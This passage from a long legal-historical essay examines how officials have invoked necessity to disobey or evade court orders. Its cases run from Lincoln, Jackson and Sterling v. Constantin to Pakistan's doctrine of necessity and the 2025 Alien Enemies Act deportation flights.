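Congress can also try to take habeas corpus away without declaring a suspension. The Military Commissions Act of 2006 stripped federal courts of habeas cases brought by foreigners held as enemy combatants, including those at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Suspension Clause protected the Guantánamo prisoners. Because the government did not claim that Congress had suspended the privilege, Congress could withdraw habeas corpus only if it gave the prisoners an adequate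 substitute.

Congress had offered a limited review, in which a federal appeals court checked the findings of military panels. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, said a substitute for habeas corpus must give the prisoner a real chance to show that the government was holding him by mistake. The court must also be able to correct errors, consider evidence in his favor that the panel had not heard, and order his release. The existing review failed mainly because the appeals court could not consider new evidence. Some of the prisoners had been held for six years.

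The decision leaves some room for emergencies. Kennedy said that courts should usually let the executive hold a prisoner for a reasonable time while it works out who he is, and that they could devise rules for delaying habeas cases when answering them would be too great a burden. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that Congress had already given these prisoners more protection than any enemy combatants had ever had, and that the Court had rejected the procedure before any prisoner had used it.

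In November 2008 a district judge found the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene and four other detainees too weak to justify holding them and ordered the government to release them. The government sent Boumediene to France the following May. Nobody in the administration said that wartime danger excused the government from obeying, even though it had argued for years that judges had no authority to hear such cases.

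The adequate-substitute rule limits what Congress can do quietly. To keep prisoners from the courts altogether, it must openly suspend the privilege of habeas corpus, during a rebellion or invasion, and take the blame.

Suspending habeas corpus does not help an official who faces a court order about money or property, but Congress can change the law on which such an order rests. In 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling unlawfully obstructed navigation. Congress declared the bridge lawful a few months later, and in 1856 the Court accepted that its order could no longer be enforced.

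### Jefferson's officer

Sometimes nobody can change the law in time. Thomas Jefferson considered what an officer should do then in *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, a letter he wrote in September 1810, after leaving the presidency. Colvin had asked whether high officers sometimes have a duty to go beyond the law, and Jefferson thought they do. He wrote that obeying the written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one, and that whoever loses the country by following the law too scrupulously loses the law as well.

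Lincoln made nearly the same argument as Jefferson half a century later but maintained that he had broken no law. Jefferson's officer knows he has broken the law, and has to decide "at his own peril" whether the case is grave enough and then trust to "the justice of his country".

Jefferson's main example was General James Wilkinson, who commanded at New Orleans when Aaron Burr was gathering men up the Mississippi in the winter of 1806. Wilkinson expected Burr from one direction and a British fleet from the other. He seized suspected conspirators and sent them to Washington, although the law entitled them to a trial where he arrested them. A British fleet was never a danger, and Burr's band collapsed before it reached the Mississippi. Jefferson argued that the public had to judge Wilkinson by what he believed at the time.

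This is reasonable as far as it goes, but the letter does not mention that Wilkinson had also kept prisoners for whom judges had issued writs of habeas corpus. It lists "apathy of the judges" among the circumstances that justified him, but an officer who has just lost in court will usually think the judge apathetic. Jefferson was not impartial, since Wilkinson had been the government's chief witness against Burr.

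Jefferson excluded officers with petty duties, and cases where "time allowed for a legal course". But he also applied his principle where nothing threatened the country. He imagined a president who could buy Florida cheaply three weeks before Congress was due to meet. If Congress was likely to approve, the president should probably wait. If he foresaw that John Randolph, a troublesome Virginia congressman, would stall until the chance had gone, he should buy the land and ask forgiveness. In most years, a president can find a good bargain and an opponent likely to delay it.

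### Gross's model of open lawbreaking

The law professor Oren Gross built a theory on this idea in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He compares three ways a constitutional government can respond to a violent crisis. It can apply its ordinary rules unchanged. It can accommodate the crisis, with judges reading the constitution more loosely or legislators passing special laws. Or its officials can act outside the law when they believe they must, admit it publicly, and let the people ratify or reject what they did.

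In extreme cases, Gross would rather have an official break the law and admit it than have the law accommodate emergency measures, because he thinks those measures spread into ordinary law. In *Misguided Response*, a Boston Review essay, he criticizes the belief that a government can keep its counterterrorism measures separate from its ordinary law. People get used to the measures, court decisions approving them remain precedents, and agencies set up for the crisis stay open. If an official admits that she broke the law, the law stays as it was.

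The public might ratify the official's act through a statute, a pardon, a jury that declines to convict her, or an election. It might also refuse, and Gross relies on that uncertainty to make her hesitate. Lincoln would have met only some of Gross's conditions in 1861. He reported to Congress in July, but he had kept the order to Scott from the public for months, and he denied that it was illegal when he defended it.

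*Secrets and Lies*, an article about intelligence agencies, associates the opposing view with the legal theorist David Dyzenhaus. On that view, Gross underestimates how well a legal system can handle a crisis and overestimates how willing a nervous public is to restrain its officials. The point about the public is hard to answer, because Gross himself says that emergency measures tend to divide "us" from "them", and the voters who would judge the official are seldom the people she locked up. Secret lawbreaking is also a problem, since people cannot ratify or reject something they have not heard about.

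### Andrew Jackson pays his fine

General Andrew Jackson is the closest American example of an officer who defied a judge and then accepted his punishment. He put New Orleans under martial law in December 1814, beat the British there on 8 January 1815, and was still enforcing martial law in early March. Britain and the United States had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty in Washington on 17 February, and the city had heard reports of peace, but Jackson had no official notice.

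Louis Louaillier, a member of the state legislature, criticized Jackson in a newspaper, and Jackson arrested him. Dominick Hall, the federal judge, issued a writ of habeas corpus for Louaillier, so Jackson arrested Hall too and had soldiers take him out of the city. Official word of the peace arrived within days. Hall came back, summoned Jackson for contempt and fined him $1,000, which Jackson paid.

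Jackson's claim of necessity was weak, since the battle was two months past and the prisoner's offense was a newspaper article. The case is a much better example of submission to a court, because Jackson was the most popular man in the country and still came to court and paid a fine imposed by a judge he had recently expelled.

The refund that the government's lawyers cited in *Milligan* came in 1844. By then Jackson had served two terms as president and was in the last year or so of his life, and Democrats had pressed for the refund as a tribute to him. Members were voting on his reputation as well as on what he did in New Orleans in 1815. Lincoln retold the story in his public letter to Erastus Corning in June 1863, as a reason not to worry about military arrests, and called the refund Congress's "subsequent approval" of Jackson's conduct. Gross hoped that open lawbreaking would set no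 precedent, but Lincoln was using Jackson's as one 48 years later.

### Who bears the risk

Jefferson's and Gross's arguments both depend on the official facing a real chance of punishment. Officials in the early United States did, at least formally, because anyone they wronged could sue them personally and orders from above were no defense. In 1804 the Supreme Court held George Little, a navy captain, liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he had followed President Adams's instructions. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. An officer who lost in court could petition Congress for a private bill to cover what he owed. Such relief was fairly routine, and *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (2010) argues that standard histories of official liability leave it out. Officers rarely bore the cost themselves, but the victims got their money and a court had ruled that the officer broke the law.

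The 1863 Act took away both of those benefits. It made the president's order a defense in any court and barred suits begun more than two years after the wrong, or after the Act if the wrong came first. Randall points out that this was immunity, not indemnity, since nobody compensated the victim. Thaddeus Stevens, who wrote the protective part of the House bill, did not think Lincoln had the power to suspend habeas corpus. Thirty-seven representatives signed a protest that the Act did not distinguish between a zealous officer and a miscreant.

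The officers had reason to be afraid. Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, reportedly said that if such cases succeeded he would spend at least a thousand years in prison. By September 1865 about three thousand suits were pending against Union officers in Kentucky, where former Confederates were regaining influence. One officer there faced a charge of horse stealing for taking horses to chase guerrillas. Many state judges thought the Act unconstitutional and ignored it. In 1866 Congress extended the protection to verbal orders and made state judges liable for damages if they kept hearing a case after its transfer to federal court. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's main provisions, and in *Mitchell v. Clark* (1884) it described acts of indemnity as "passed by all governments when the occasion requires it."

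If that is right, an official whose side wins can usually expect protection, and the uncertainty that Gross relies on mostly disappears. An official who disobeys a court order may not have to wait for Congress, because the president, who may have told him to disobey, can pardon criminal contempt.

In 1866 Congress considered a better arrangement, an amendment that would have let victims sue and had the United States pay the damages. This would have protected the officers while still letting a court rule on each arrest. Congress dropped the idea after opponents said that it would cost too much, that juries would be generous with public money, and that officers and plaintiffs would collude to split the award.

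## How far emergency claims against courts spread, 1861 to 2009

Defenders of a necessity exception attach conditions to it, chiefly that the government's survival is in danger and the legislature cannot act in time. Officials who disobey a court seldom face consequences, so keeping the exception narrow depends mostly on these conditions. Whether they can keep it narrow depends partly on what happened after officials began to treat necessity as a reason for disregarding a court.

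The cases below are famous because a general, a governor or a president clashed with a judge, or nearly did, so they are not a representative sample. Officials who quietly obeyed in a real emergency left little record, as did those who disobeyed when nobody sued. We can therefore learn from these cases how such claims grow, but not how often.

### Lincoln's suspension

In a letter of 25 April 1861, Lincoln told General Winfield Scott to wait and see whether the Maryland legislature would turn against the Union. If it did, Scott could bombard the state's cities and, "in the extremist necessity", suspend habeas corpus. It is startling that Lincoln treated suspension as a more extreme step than bombardment. Yoo takes the letter as the first official mention of suspension. Two days later Lincoln authorized suspension along the railway between Philadelphia and Washington.

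Lincoln then suspended the privilege in Florida on 10 May, and extended the railway corridor to New York in July and to Maine by October. On 24 September 1862, two days after announcing that he would free slaves in rebel territory, he suspended habeas corpus throughout the country for anyone the military held. He also put under martial law people who resisted the draft, discouraged enlistment or committed "any disloyal practice". Congress did not authorize any of this until the following March.

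The kinds of people the Army arrested also changed. In April 1861 Lincoln refused to let Scott arrest Maryland's legislators, but that summer he ordered the arrest of some of them. In 1863 a general arrested a politician for a speech. In 1864 the Army used jets of cold water to force confessions from men it suspected of desertion, according to Neely (2018), in *Lincoln and the Constitution*. Nobody had defended such treatment in the 1861 arguments about the railway bridges. Some of the men were from Ireland and had never enlisted, and the practice came to light because British diplomats complained.

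Yoo reports an estimate that the military arrested 864 civilians before the War Department took over the arrests in 1862. For the whole war, the historian James Randall estimated about 13,500. Neely earlier estimated about 12,600 and now writes of "15,000 or more". The records are incomplete, so these figures are probably best read as a range.

Lincoln's defenders can fairly say that the suspension grew because the war did, since there was no draft to resist in April 1861. Of the first 864 prisoners, about half came from the border states and a third from the South, so few were northern critics of the president. Neely proposes judging wartime security measures by whether the president won the war and whether the measures were proportionate to the threat, stayed on their original targets, and stopped when the threat did. He thinks no American president has failed altogether, since none has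 used such measures to destroy the opposition party. He says the last test cannot be applied to Lincoln, who died before the threat had ended.

Lincoln's record is poor on the third question. The reason he gave in April 1861, that troops could not reach the capital, applied to very few of the later arrests.

### Governor Sterling's oil wells

In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas, a former president of Humble Oil, declared an insurrection to limit oil production. The huge new East Texas field had flooded the market, and crude oil sold for as little as ten cents a barrel. The legislature passed a new conservation law in August, and on the 16th Sterling proclaimed martial law in several counties and sent in the National Guard to shut the wells.

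The wells reopened in September under limits set by the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil in Texas. On 13 October some producers sued in federal court, and a judge temporarily barred the commission from holding them below 5,000 barrels a well. The commission obeyed, but Sterling then ordered his general, Jacob Wolters, to limit each well to 165 barrels a day. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) records that this was the same limit the commission had set on 10 October and could no longer enforce. Sterling cut it to 150 barrels on 28 October, 125 on 6 November, and later 100.

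Sterling and Wolters testified that the orders had nothing to do with prices. They said reports had convinced them that unless the field produced less than 400,000 barrels a day, people would dynamite wells and a "warlike riot" would follow. Three federal judges heard the evidence and found no riot, no closed courts and no failure of the civil authorities. The only interference with a court had been Wolters's own refusal to obey the judge. But the judges also found that the two men sincerely but wrongly believed a federal court had no jurisdiction over them during martial law. Like Bates in 1861, Sterling and Wolters denied the court's power as well as claiming an emergency.

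The state's lawyers also followed Bates, arguing that only the governor could judge the emergency and that a tyrannical governor could be impeached. They suggested that a court might hold him accountable after the emergency, but were careful not to concede this.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes rejected the argument for a unanimous Court. If it were right, he wrote, "the fiat of a state Governor" would be the supreme law of the land. Hughes accepted that a governor's decision to call out troops is conclusive and that he has some room for honest mistakes in putting down disorder, but courts decide whether he has gone too far. Hughes quoted an 1851 opinion by Chief Justice Taney about an officer who had seized a trader's goods in wartime. The Court held there that "the emergency must be shown to exist" to justify the seizure. Ten years before *Merryman*, then, Taney was willing to hear a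 plea of necessity from an officer who came to court to prove it.

The violence that Sterling predicted did not come before the ruling or because of it. Oil rose to more than a dollar a barrel, and Time's *Courts & Oil* credited the actions of the governors of Texas and Oklahoma, noting that Sterling "had to defy a Federal Court to do it." The case supports Justice Jackson's worry about incentives better than any other in this section, because Sterling used the emergency to impose the same production limit that the judge had just blocked.

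### Generals and writs in Ireland and Hawaii

In 1921 the British Army was fighting Irish republicans under martial law in eight southern counties. A military court sentenced John Egan to death for possessing ammunition. Other Irish judges had refused to interfere with such courts while the fighting lasted. A truce began on 11 July, and later that month Sir Charles O'Connor, the Master of the Rolls in Ireland and a senior judge, ruled for Egan. He held that Parliament had given the Army special courts by statute in 1920, so the Army could not also set up its own military courts.

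The commander in Ireland, General Sir Nevil Macready, refused to obey O'Connor's writ of habeas corpus, and O'Connor ordered Macready's arrest for contempt. Macready wrote in his memoirs that he had been prepared to arrest anyone who came to carry out the order, including the judge. The British government avoided the clash by releasing Egan, while insisting that it did not accept the ruling. Egan's release did no visible harm, but the truce had already stopped most of the fighting, so this is only weak evidence against the Army's fears.

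General Robert Richardson's 1943 dispute with Delbert Metzger, a federal judge in Hawaii, resembled *Merryman* even more closely. The territory's governor had suspended habeas corpus hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, as an act of Congress allowed. In February 1943 his successor, Ingram Stainback, issued a proclamation that returned some functions to civilian government but was unclear about habeas corpus. Two naturalized citizens born in Germany, Walter Glockner and Erwin Seifert, then asked Metzger to free them from internment. He ruled on 16 August that the proclamation had restored habeas corpus.

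The *Memorandum of Chronology, Hawaiian Habeas Corpus Cases* (1943), a government record, describes the clash day by day. On 17 August a deputy marshal waited beside Richardson's car to serve him with the writs, but military police held the deputy back. Four days later the US attorney accepted the writs for Richardson and offered a written answer, which Metzger refused to take unless the Army produced the prisoners. On 25 August Metzger held Richardson in contempt and fined him $5,000. About fifteen minutes later an officer served Metzger with General Orders No. 31, which forbade anyone in Hawaii to take part in habeas corpus proceedings. The order named Metzger and threatened violators with a military trial and prison. The chronology gives the maximum term as one year, while a newspaper report of the time, *General and Judge*, gives it as five.

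Richardson had a respectable argument for the suspension. Metzger had not seen a January 1943 letter in which three government departments told the president that the suspension would continue. The Justice Department thought the suspension valid and wanted to prove it on appeal. But Richardson maintained that no court could even consider the question, and the appeals court's opinion in *Kahanamoku v. Duncan* says he evidently thought this applied to the Supreme Court too.

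Richardson's reasons appear in the *War Department Telegram to the Assistant Secretary of War from General Richardson*, dated 14 October 1943. By then he had agreed to withdraw the order. He complained that Metzger had insisted on having him in court to question him about whether martial law was valid and necessary. He proposed sending the prisoners to the mainland, which would end their cases. He would also send the only two other German Americans he was holding, so that any future case would "have to be that of a Japanese". He kept a narrower order ready in case Metzger went back on their understanding. It would have let prisoners challenge their detention but barred any judge from making the Army produce or release them until the appeals were over. Congress had allowed something close to this during the Civil War, but Richardson would have been giving himself the power.

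The Army moved Glockner and Seifert to the mainland and freed them. Densho Encyclopedia's *Seifert and Glockner cases* records that Metzger cut the fine to $100 and that President Roosevelt pardoned Richardson in January 1944. No one appealed, so nobody settled whether the general could keep a judge from examining the emergency.

Metzger finally examined the claim in the case of Lloyd Duncan, a civilian shipfitter whom the military arrested in February 1944 for assaulting two Marine sentries. A military court sentenced him to six months. When Duncan asked Metzger for a writ of habeas corpus in March, Richardson and Admiral Chester Nimitz opposed it with sworn statements that Hawaii was in "imminent danger" of invasion. Metzger issued the writ anyway. Under questioning at the hearing in April, both commanders admitted that a sizable Japanese invasion was very improbable, according to Densho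 Encyclopedia's *Duncan v. Kahanamoku*. The American victory at Midway had ended any real threat in June 1942. After these admissions, the government's lawyer relied mainly on the supposed disloyalty of Japanese Americans.

Meanwhile the military courts had become the usual way to try crimes. Of the 22,480 trials in the Army's Honolulu courts in 1942 and 1943, 99 percent ended in conviction. One judge heard 819 people plead not guilty and convicted all of them. Prisoners could shorten their sentences by giving blood. Metzger ruled for Duncan on 13 April 1944, but an appeals court reversed him. The Supreme Court ruled for Duncan by six votes to two in February 1946, sixteen months after martial law ended. It held that Congress had not meant to let military courts replace civilian ones in Hawaii.

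### Roosevelt's two warnings

President Franklin Roosevelt twice considered disobeying the Supreme Court if it ruled against him, but neither ruling came. The first dispute concerned gold clauses, which were promises in contracts and government bonds to pay in gold or its equivalent value. In 1933 his administration took the dollar off the gold standard, and Congress cancelled these clauses. Vladeck's *The Gold Clause Cases* quotes an estimate that more than $100 billion of debt contained them. After the government devalued the dollar, a creditor who could enforce the clause would have collected an extra 69 cents on every dollar.

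On the evening of 10 January 1935, in the week the justices heard the cases, Roosevelt met his Treasury advisers. Robert Jackson, then a Treasury lawyer, recalled the president saying he could not accept an adverse decision. "Outright defiance of the Court was possible," Jackson wrote, but The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025) notes that he did not say who suggested it or how seriously. The group also discussed adding justices to the Court. Seventeen years later, in the steel case, Jackson warned that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies.

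Roosevelt prepared but never delivered a speech in which he said that carrying out the decision would so endanger the people that "I am compelled to look beyond the letter of the law to the spirit" (Rauchway, 2024, *Compelled to look beyond*). He was applying Lincoln's necessity argument to an economic depression.

Baude, in *Jurisdiction and Constitutional Crisis*, thinks the plan behind the speech was mostly lawful. Losing the case that worried the government most would have cost it $10,000, owed to one bondholder. The other bondholders would have had to sue, and the government planned to claim sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue it without its consent, which would have left the courts without jurisdiction. Baude admits that a planned 90-day moratorium on the bonds had no obvious basis of this kind, and that the plan covered private contracts less well. His reading fits the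 plan better than the speech, in which a listener would have heard a president put necessity above a Supreme Court decision. A later president could have quoted the speech without mentioning sovereign immunity.

On 18 February the government won by five votes to four. In the bond case the Court held that Congress could not cancel the government's own promises, but that the bondholder had suffered no loss and so could not collect. In his *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds* of 27 June 1935, Roosevelt asked Congress to withdraw the government's consent to such suits. Congress did, giving him by statute much of what he had been preparing to take on his own authority.

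Nobody can say whether a government loss would have caused the collapse Roosevelt feared. Justice James McReynolds, dissenting, was sure the government's victory would bring "moral and financial chaos," but it did not.

A threat to disobey can also influence a court before it rules. Whittington, a constitutional scholar, describes credible public rumors that Roosevelt would declare martial law and disband the Court if he lost. Vladeck says the justices may have heard about the plans, or may have agreed with the administration about the economic danger. Both explanations are plausible because the Court's reasoning about damages was so poor, but nobody has direct evidence that a rumor changed a vote.

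The other warning came in 1942, after German submarines had landed eight saboteurs on the East Coast. Roosevelt set up a military commission to try them and proclaimed that they could not seek any remedy in the courts. He reportedly told his attorney general, Francis Biddle, that he would not hand the men over even if a court ordered it. Today in Civil Liberties History repeats the story, which comes from Biddle's memoirs. By most accounts, Justice Owen Roberts told his colleagues before the hearing that Biddle feared the president would have the men shot whatever the Court decided.

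The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case anyway, as *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), and moved fast. The justices heard argument on 29 and 30 July and upheld the commission on 31 July. They published their reasons on 29 October, after the Army had executed six of the men on 8 August. The saboteurs had been in custody since June and could no longer hurt anyone, so the emergency did not require haste or disobeying a judge.

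Roosevelt did not disobey a court in either case. After the attacks of 2001, however, President George W. Bush modelled his own military tribunals largely on Roosevelt's 1942 order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Tribunals* explains.

### Truman gives back the mills

President Truman's steel seizure is the best evidence of what a president may have to give up to obey a court. He took over the mills on 8 April 1952, saying that a strike would endanger soldiers in Korea. When the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, he returned the mills the same day and the steelworkers walked out.

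The strike lasted 53 days and stopped most of the country's steel production. Factories that needed steel laid off workers, and in July the Army reportedly closed its largest shell plant for lack of steel. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, said that no enemy could have crippled production so badly. Some of the feared harm therefore occurred, but the fighting in Korea, which had been near stalemate for a year, went on much as before.

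The Court probably does not deserve most of the blame. Truman could have asked a judge for an injunction against the strike under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which allows an 80-day pause when a strike threatens national safety. He disliked the act, which Congress had passed over his veto, and thought the workers had already waited long enough. He asked Congress for power to seize the mills, but Congress refused and urged him to use Taft-Hartley. Truman and Congress each had a lawful way to keep the mills running and chose not to use it. If Truman had defied the Court, he would also have overridden Congress's refusal to let him seize the mills.

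### Pakistan's doctrine of necessity

In the American cases, the Supreme Court never accepted that necessity allowed an official to disobey a judge. Pakistan's highest court accepted necessity as a source of legal power in 1955, and generals relied on that doctrine for the next half century.

In October 1954 Pakistan's governor-general, Ghulam Mohammad, dissolved the assembly that was writing the country's constitution. The assembly's president won in a provincial court, but in March 1955 the Federal Court, under Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, reversed the decision. It held that the law under which the provincial court had acted was void because no governor-general had assented to it. Dozens of other laws also lacked assent, so the ruling threatened to leave large gaps in the country's law. In May the Federal Court let the governor-general keep those laws in force until a new assembly could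 deal with them. Munir relied on a medieval English maxim that necessity makes lawful what is otherwise unlawful.

This was a modest use of the idea, and it met several of the conditions its defenders set. It was temporary, it kept existing laws in force, and a new assembly met within months. Munir later defended his rulings partly by arguing that the court could not have enforced a decision against the government, and that trying would have caused chaos. American judges in 1861 had said much the same about the Army.

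Later uses went further. In 1958 Munir's court upheld a military takeover on the theory that a successful revolution makes its own law. Judges in Uganda relied on that ruling in 1966. Pakistan's Supreme Court rejected it in 1972, after the general who had most recently ruled under martial law had lost power. In 1977 General Zia ul-Haq seized power and promised elections within 90 days. The Supreme Court upheld his coup on grounds of necessity, expecting him to hold elections soon and judges to remain able to review his actions. He held no elections for over seven years. In 1981 he took away the power of review and required judges to swear a new oath. Chief Justice Anwarul Haq, who had led the court in the 1977 case, refused and left the bench.

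In 2000 the court upheld General Pervez Musharraf's October 1999 coup on the same ground, and this time gave him three years to hold elections. He met the deadline but remained both president and head of the army.

On 3 November 2007 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, proclaimed an emergency and suspended the constitution. The Supreme Court was about to decide whether he could be elected president while still army chief. He blamed terrorism and judges who, he said, were obstructing the fight against it. That day seven judges under Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry ordered the government not to go ahead, and ordered officers and officials not to obey the proclamation. Soldiers removed the judges from the court, and Musharraf confined Chaudhry to his house. Later that month a Supreme Court made up of judges who had taken a new oath upheld the emergency and dismissed the challenges to Musharraf's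 election.

Militants continued their attacks during and after the emergency. Musharraf ended it in December and resigned in August 2008. Lawyers' protests got Chaudhry his post back in March 2009. On 31 July 2009 a bench of fourteen judges declared the emergency unconstitutional and rejected necessity as a justification for it.

The record of Pakistan's top court is mixed. Chaudhry had sat on the bench that upheld the 1999 coup, and in 2009 he was judging his own removal. The court rejected military rule in 1972 and again in 2009, both times after the general in question had lost power. Better rulings might not have stopped the coups, since the army had the guns. But every general who took power wanted the court's approval, and the 1955 and 1977 decisions made that approval easier to give.

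### The cases side by side

The table lists *Merryman* for comparison and separates a court's first answer from the final one, because the gap between them was often large.

| Case | Emergency claimed | Court's order, made or expected | What officials did | How long the court took | Did the feared harm come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Merryman*, 1861 | Rebels cutting off Washington | Bring the prisoner to court | General refused | 2 days after the writ | Not tested; he went home on bail in July |
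| *Egan*, 1921 | Guerrilla war in Ireland | Bring the prisoner to court | General refused; government freed him | Weeks | No, but a truce had begun |
| *Sterling*, 1931–32 | Insurrection over oil | Let the wells produce | Governor reimposed the limit by military order | Days; 14 months for the final ruling | No |
| Gold clauses, 1935 | Financial collapse | Expected: pay the value in gold | Prepared a speech of refusal | About 6 weeks after argument began | Not tested; government won |
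| *Quirin*, 1942 | Sabotage | Expected: hand over the saboteurs | President reportedly said he would refuse | 1 day after argument | Not tested; government won |
| Glockner and Seifert, 1943 | Invasion of Hawaii | Bring the prisoners to court | General refused and threatened the judge | 7 weeks; no final ruling | No; the Army freed both men |
| *Duncan*, 1944–46 | Invasion and disloyalty | Free the prisoner | Appealed | 1 month; nearly 2 years for the final ruling | No |
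| Steel seizure, 1952 | Shortage of arms in Korea | Return the mills | Obeyed | 3 weeks; 8 weeks for the final ruling | Partly, in a 53-day strike |
| Pakistan, 2007–09 | Terrorism and obstructive judges | Do not impose the emergency | Army removed the judges | Same day; 21 months for the final ruling | Attacks continued despite the emergency |

Judges usually gave a first ruling quickly. The slowest in the table took seven weeks, in a case about two men whom the Army had already held for months. Final rulings took anywhere from a day to two years, and the government caused much of the difference. The Supreme Court decided the saboteur and steel mill cases quickly because the administration wanted a ruling. In Hawaii the Army sent its prisoners away before anyone could appeal, so the final decision on the Army's courts there came in another case, after the war. An official who delays a case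 this way has a weak claim that the courts are too slow for emergencies.

Taney's ruling in *Merryman* and the Court's in *Quirin* were among the fastest, and critics have called both hasty. None of the cases involved a decision that officials had to make within minutes, so they are little evidence of whether a court could cope with one.

The last column looks bad for people who claim emergencies, but it also makes the courts look somewhat better than they should. Judges are more willing to rule against a government when the danger is small or has passed, and O'Connor and the Supreme Court in *Duncan* both ruled after the fighting had stopped. In April 1861, when Washington really was cut off, none of the famous writs had yet been issued. The table therefore has no case that shows the consequences of obeying a court at the height of a danger to the government's survival. The steel strike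 comes closest, but the government was never at risk in that case.

Most of the emergency claims that courts did not stop early grew. Lincoln's spread to new places and new kinds of prisoners, Sterling kept lowering his limit on the wells, and martial law in Hawaii outlasted the threat of invasion by more than two years. Each of these claims grew within a single emergency, under one government. Spread from one emergency to the next is harder to find in the United States. General Cadwalader's case and General Richardson's were 82 years apart, and in between, Sterling lost in the Supreme Court and his successors did not repeat his attempt. Truman had the most plausible military claim since Lincoln, and he obeyed. This record gives some support to people who favor a narrow exception. Opponents can reply that American courts kept rejecting or avoiding the claim, whereas Pakistan's courts accepted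 it, and it came back there with each coup.

### Larger samples

A few researchers have compared many countries, which avoids the bias toward famous cases but answers a slightly different question. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied natural disasters in countries with different constitutional rules on emergencies. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in disasters of similar severity, although they had expected strong emergency powers to save lives. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They favor the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

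Using data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one.

Both findings are correlations. A government that already wants more power will declare more emergencies, and a country in serious trouble may lose some of its democracy whatever its constitution provides. Lührmann and Rooney's result would look much the same if declarations were a symptom of democratic decline rather than a cause. Bjørnskov and Voigt's result is harder to explain away because governments do not choose when earthquakes happen.

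Neither study records whether officials disobeyed a court. Most of the emergencies they count were lawful declarations under a written constitution, often with a time limit or a vote in the legislature. A necessity exception to court orders would have no time limit or legislative vote unless someone wrote them in, so these results probably understate the risk of such an exception.

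## Emergency claims and court orders in the United States, 2025 and 2026

The closest recent parallel to the wartime clashes between generals and judges began on 14 March 2025, when President Donald Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act. The 1798 law lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". Presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. Trump declared that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States in league with Venezuela's government, and that officials could therefore deport its members at once.

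### J.G.G. v. Trump

Lawyers for five detained Venezuelans sued in the early hours of the next day, Saturday 15 March. That morning James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, barred the government from deporting the five. The White House published the proclamation at about four o'clock that afternoon, Washington time.

At five o'clock Boasberg held a hearing by video on whether to protect everyone the proclamation covered. He asked the government's lawyer, Drew Ensign, whether the government was likely to deport anyone under the proclamation in the next day or two. Ensign did not know. Boasberg paused the hearing at about 5:20 so Ensign could find out, and two planes carrying Venezuelans left Texas before the hearing resumed at about six.

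At about 6:45 Boasberg extended his order to everyone in custody under the proclamation. He told Ensign to inform his clients immediately, and said that any plane in the air carrying them "needs to be returned to the United States". At about 7:25 he issued a short written order, which barred the government from "removing" them but did not mention planes. A third plane left about ten minutes later, though the government said everyone on it had an ordinary deportation order.

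The first two planes stopped in Honduras and reached El Salvador around midnight, and the government handed the men over to a prison there. News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) puts the number of Venezuelans at more than 100. On Sunday morning El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, posted "Oopsie… Too late" above a headline about the judge's order, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, shared the post.

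In court the government argued that it had obeyed, not that an emergency entitled it to disobey. It said that only the written order counted, because a judge's spoken remarks were not an injunction. The written order forbade "removing" the men, and the government argued that handing them over to El Salvador did not breach it because they had already left US territory by 7:25. It added that the president has his own powers over military and foreign affairs. It also invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, to avoid giving Boasberg details of the flights.

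The argument about "removing" is not frivolous, but 40 minutes before the written order appeared, the government's lawyer had heard Boasberg explain what he wanted. Anyone unsure whether the shorter written order had dropped the instruction about planes still had more than four hours to ask him.

The government asked the appeals court to pause the order and lost on 26 March. On 7 April the Supreme Court threw the order out by five votes to four, because the men should have brought habeas petitions in Texas, where the government had been holding them. All nine justices agreed that the men were entitled to notice and a chance to object. If the government had brought the planes back, it would have won its argument that the case was in the wrong court 23 days later, and would then have had to give the men hearings. The men were already in custody and could not have hurt anyone in the meantime.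 They stayed in the Salvadoran prison until July 2025, when El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

The government responded more quickly to the Supreme Court. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 19 April 2025, the Court ordered it not to deport another group of Venezuelans held in Texas, and the government kept them in the country.

### The contempt inquiry

In April 2025 Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, even though the Supreme Court had already thrown out his order. He offered to drop the matter if the government took back custody of the men so that they could challenge their deportation. The government appealed, and in August a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set his finding aside. Gregory Katsas, one of the two judges in the majority, thought the order was too ambiguous to support a criminal charge.

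Boasberg resumed the inquiry in November 2025. The Justice Department then named Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary at the time, as the official who decided to go ahead with the transfer. In April 2026 a divided panel told Boasberg to end what it called an "intrusive" investigation. In *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, Lederman (2026) accuses senior Justice Department officials of plotting to disable judicial review, and the panel of condoning it.

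The full D.C. Circuit heard arguments over Judge Boasberg's contempt inquiry for about three hours on 29 September 2026. Brett Shumate, for the Justice Department, called the inquiry "unlawful, unnecessary and futile" and argued that investigating crimes is a job for prosecutors, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). He proposed that Boasberg instead refer Noem for contempt and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*.

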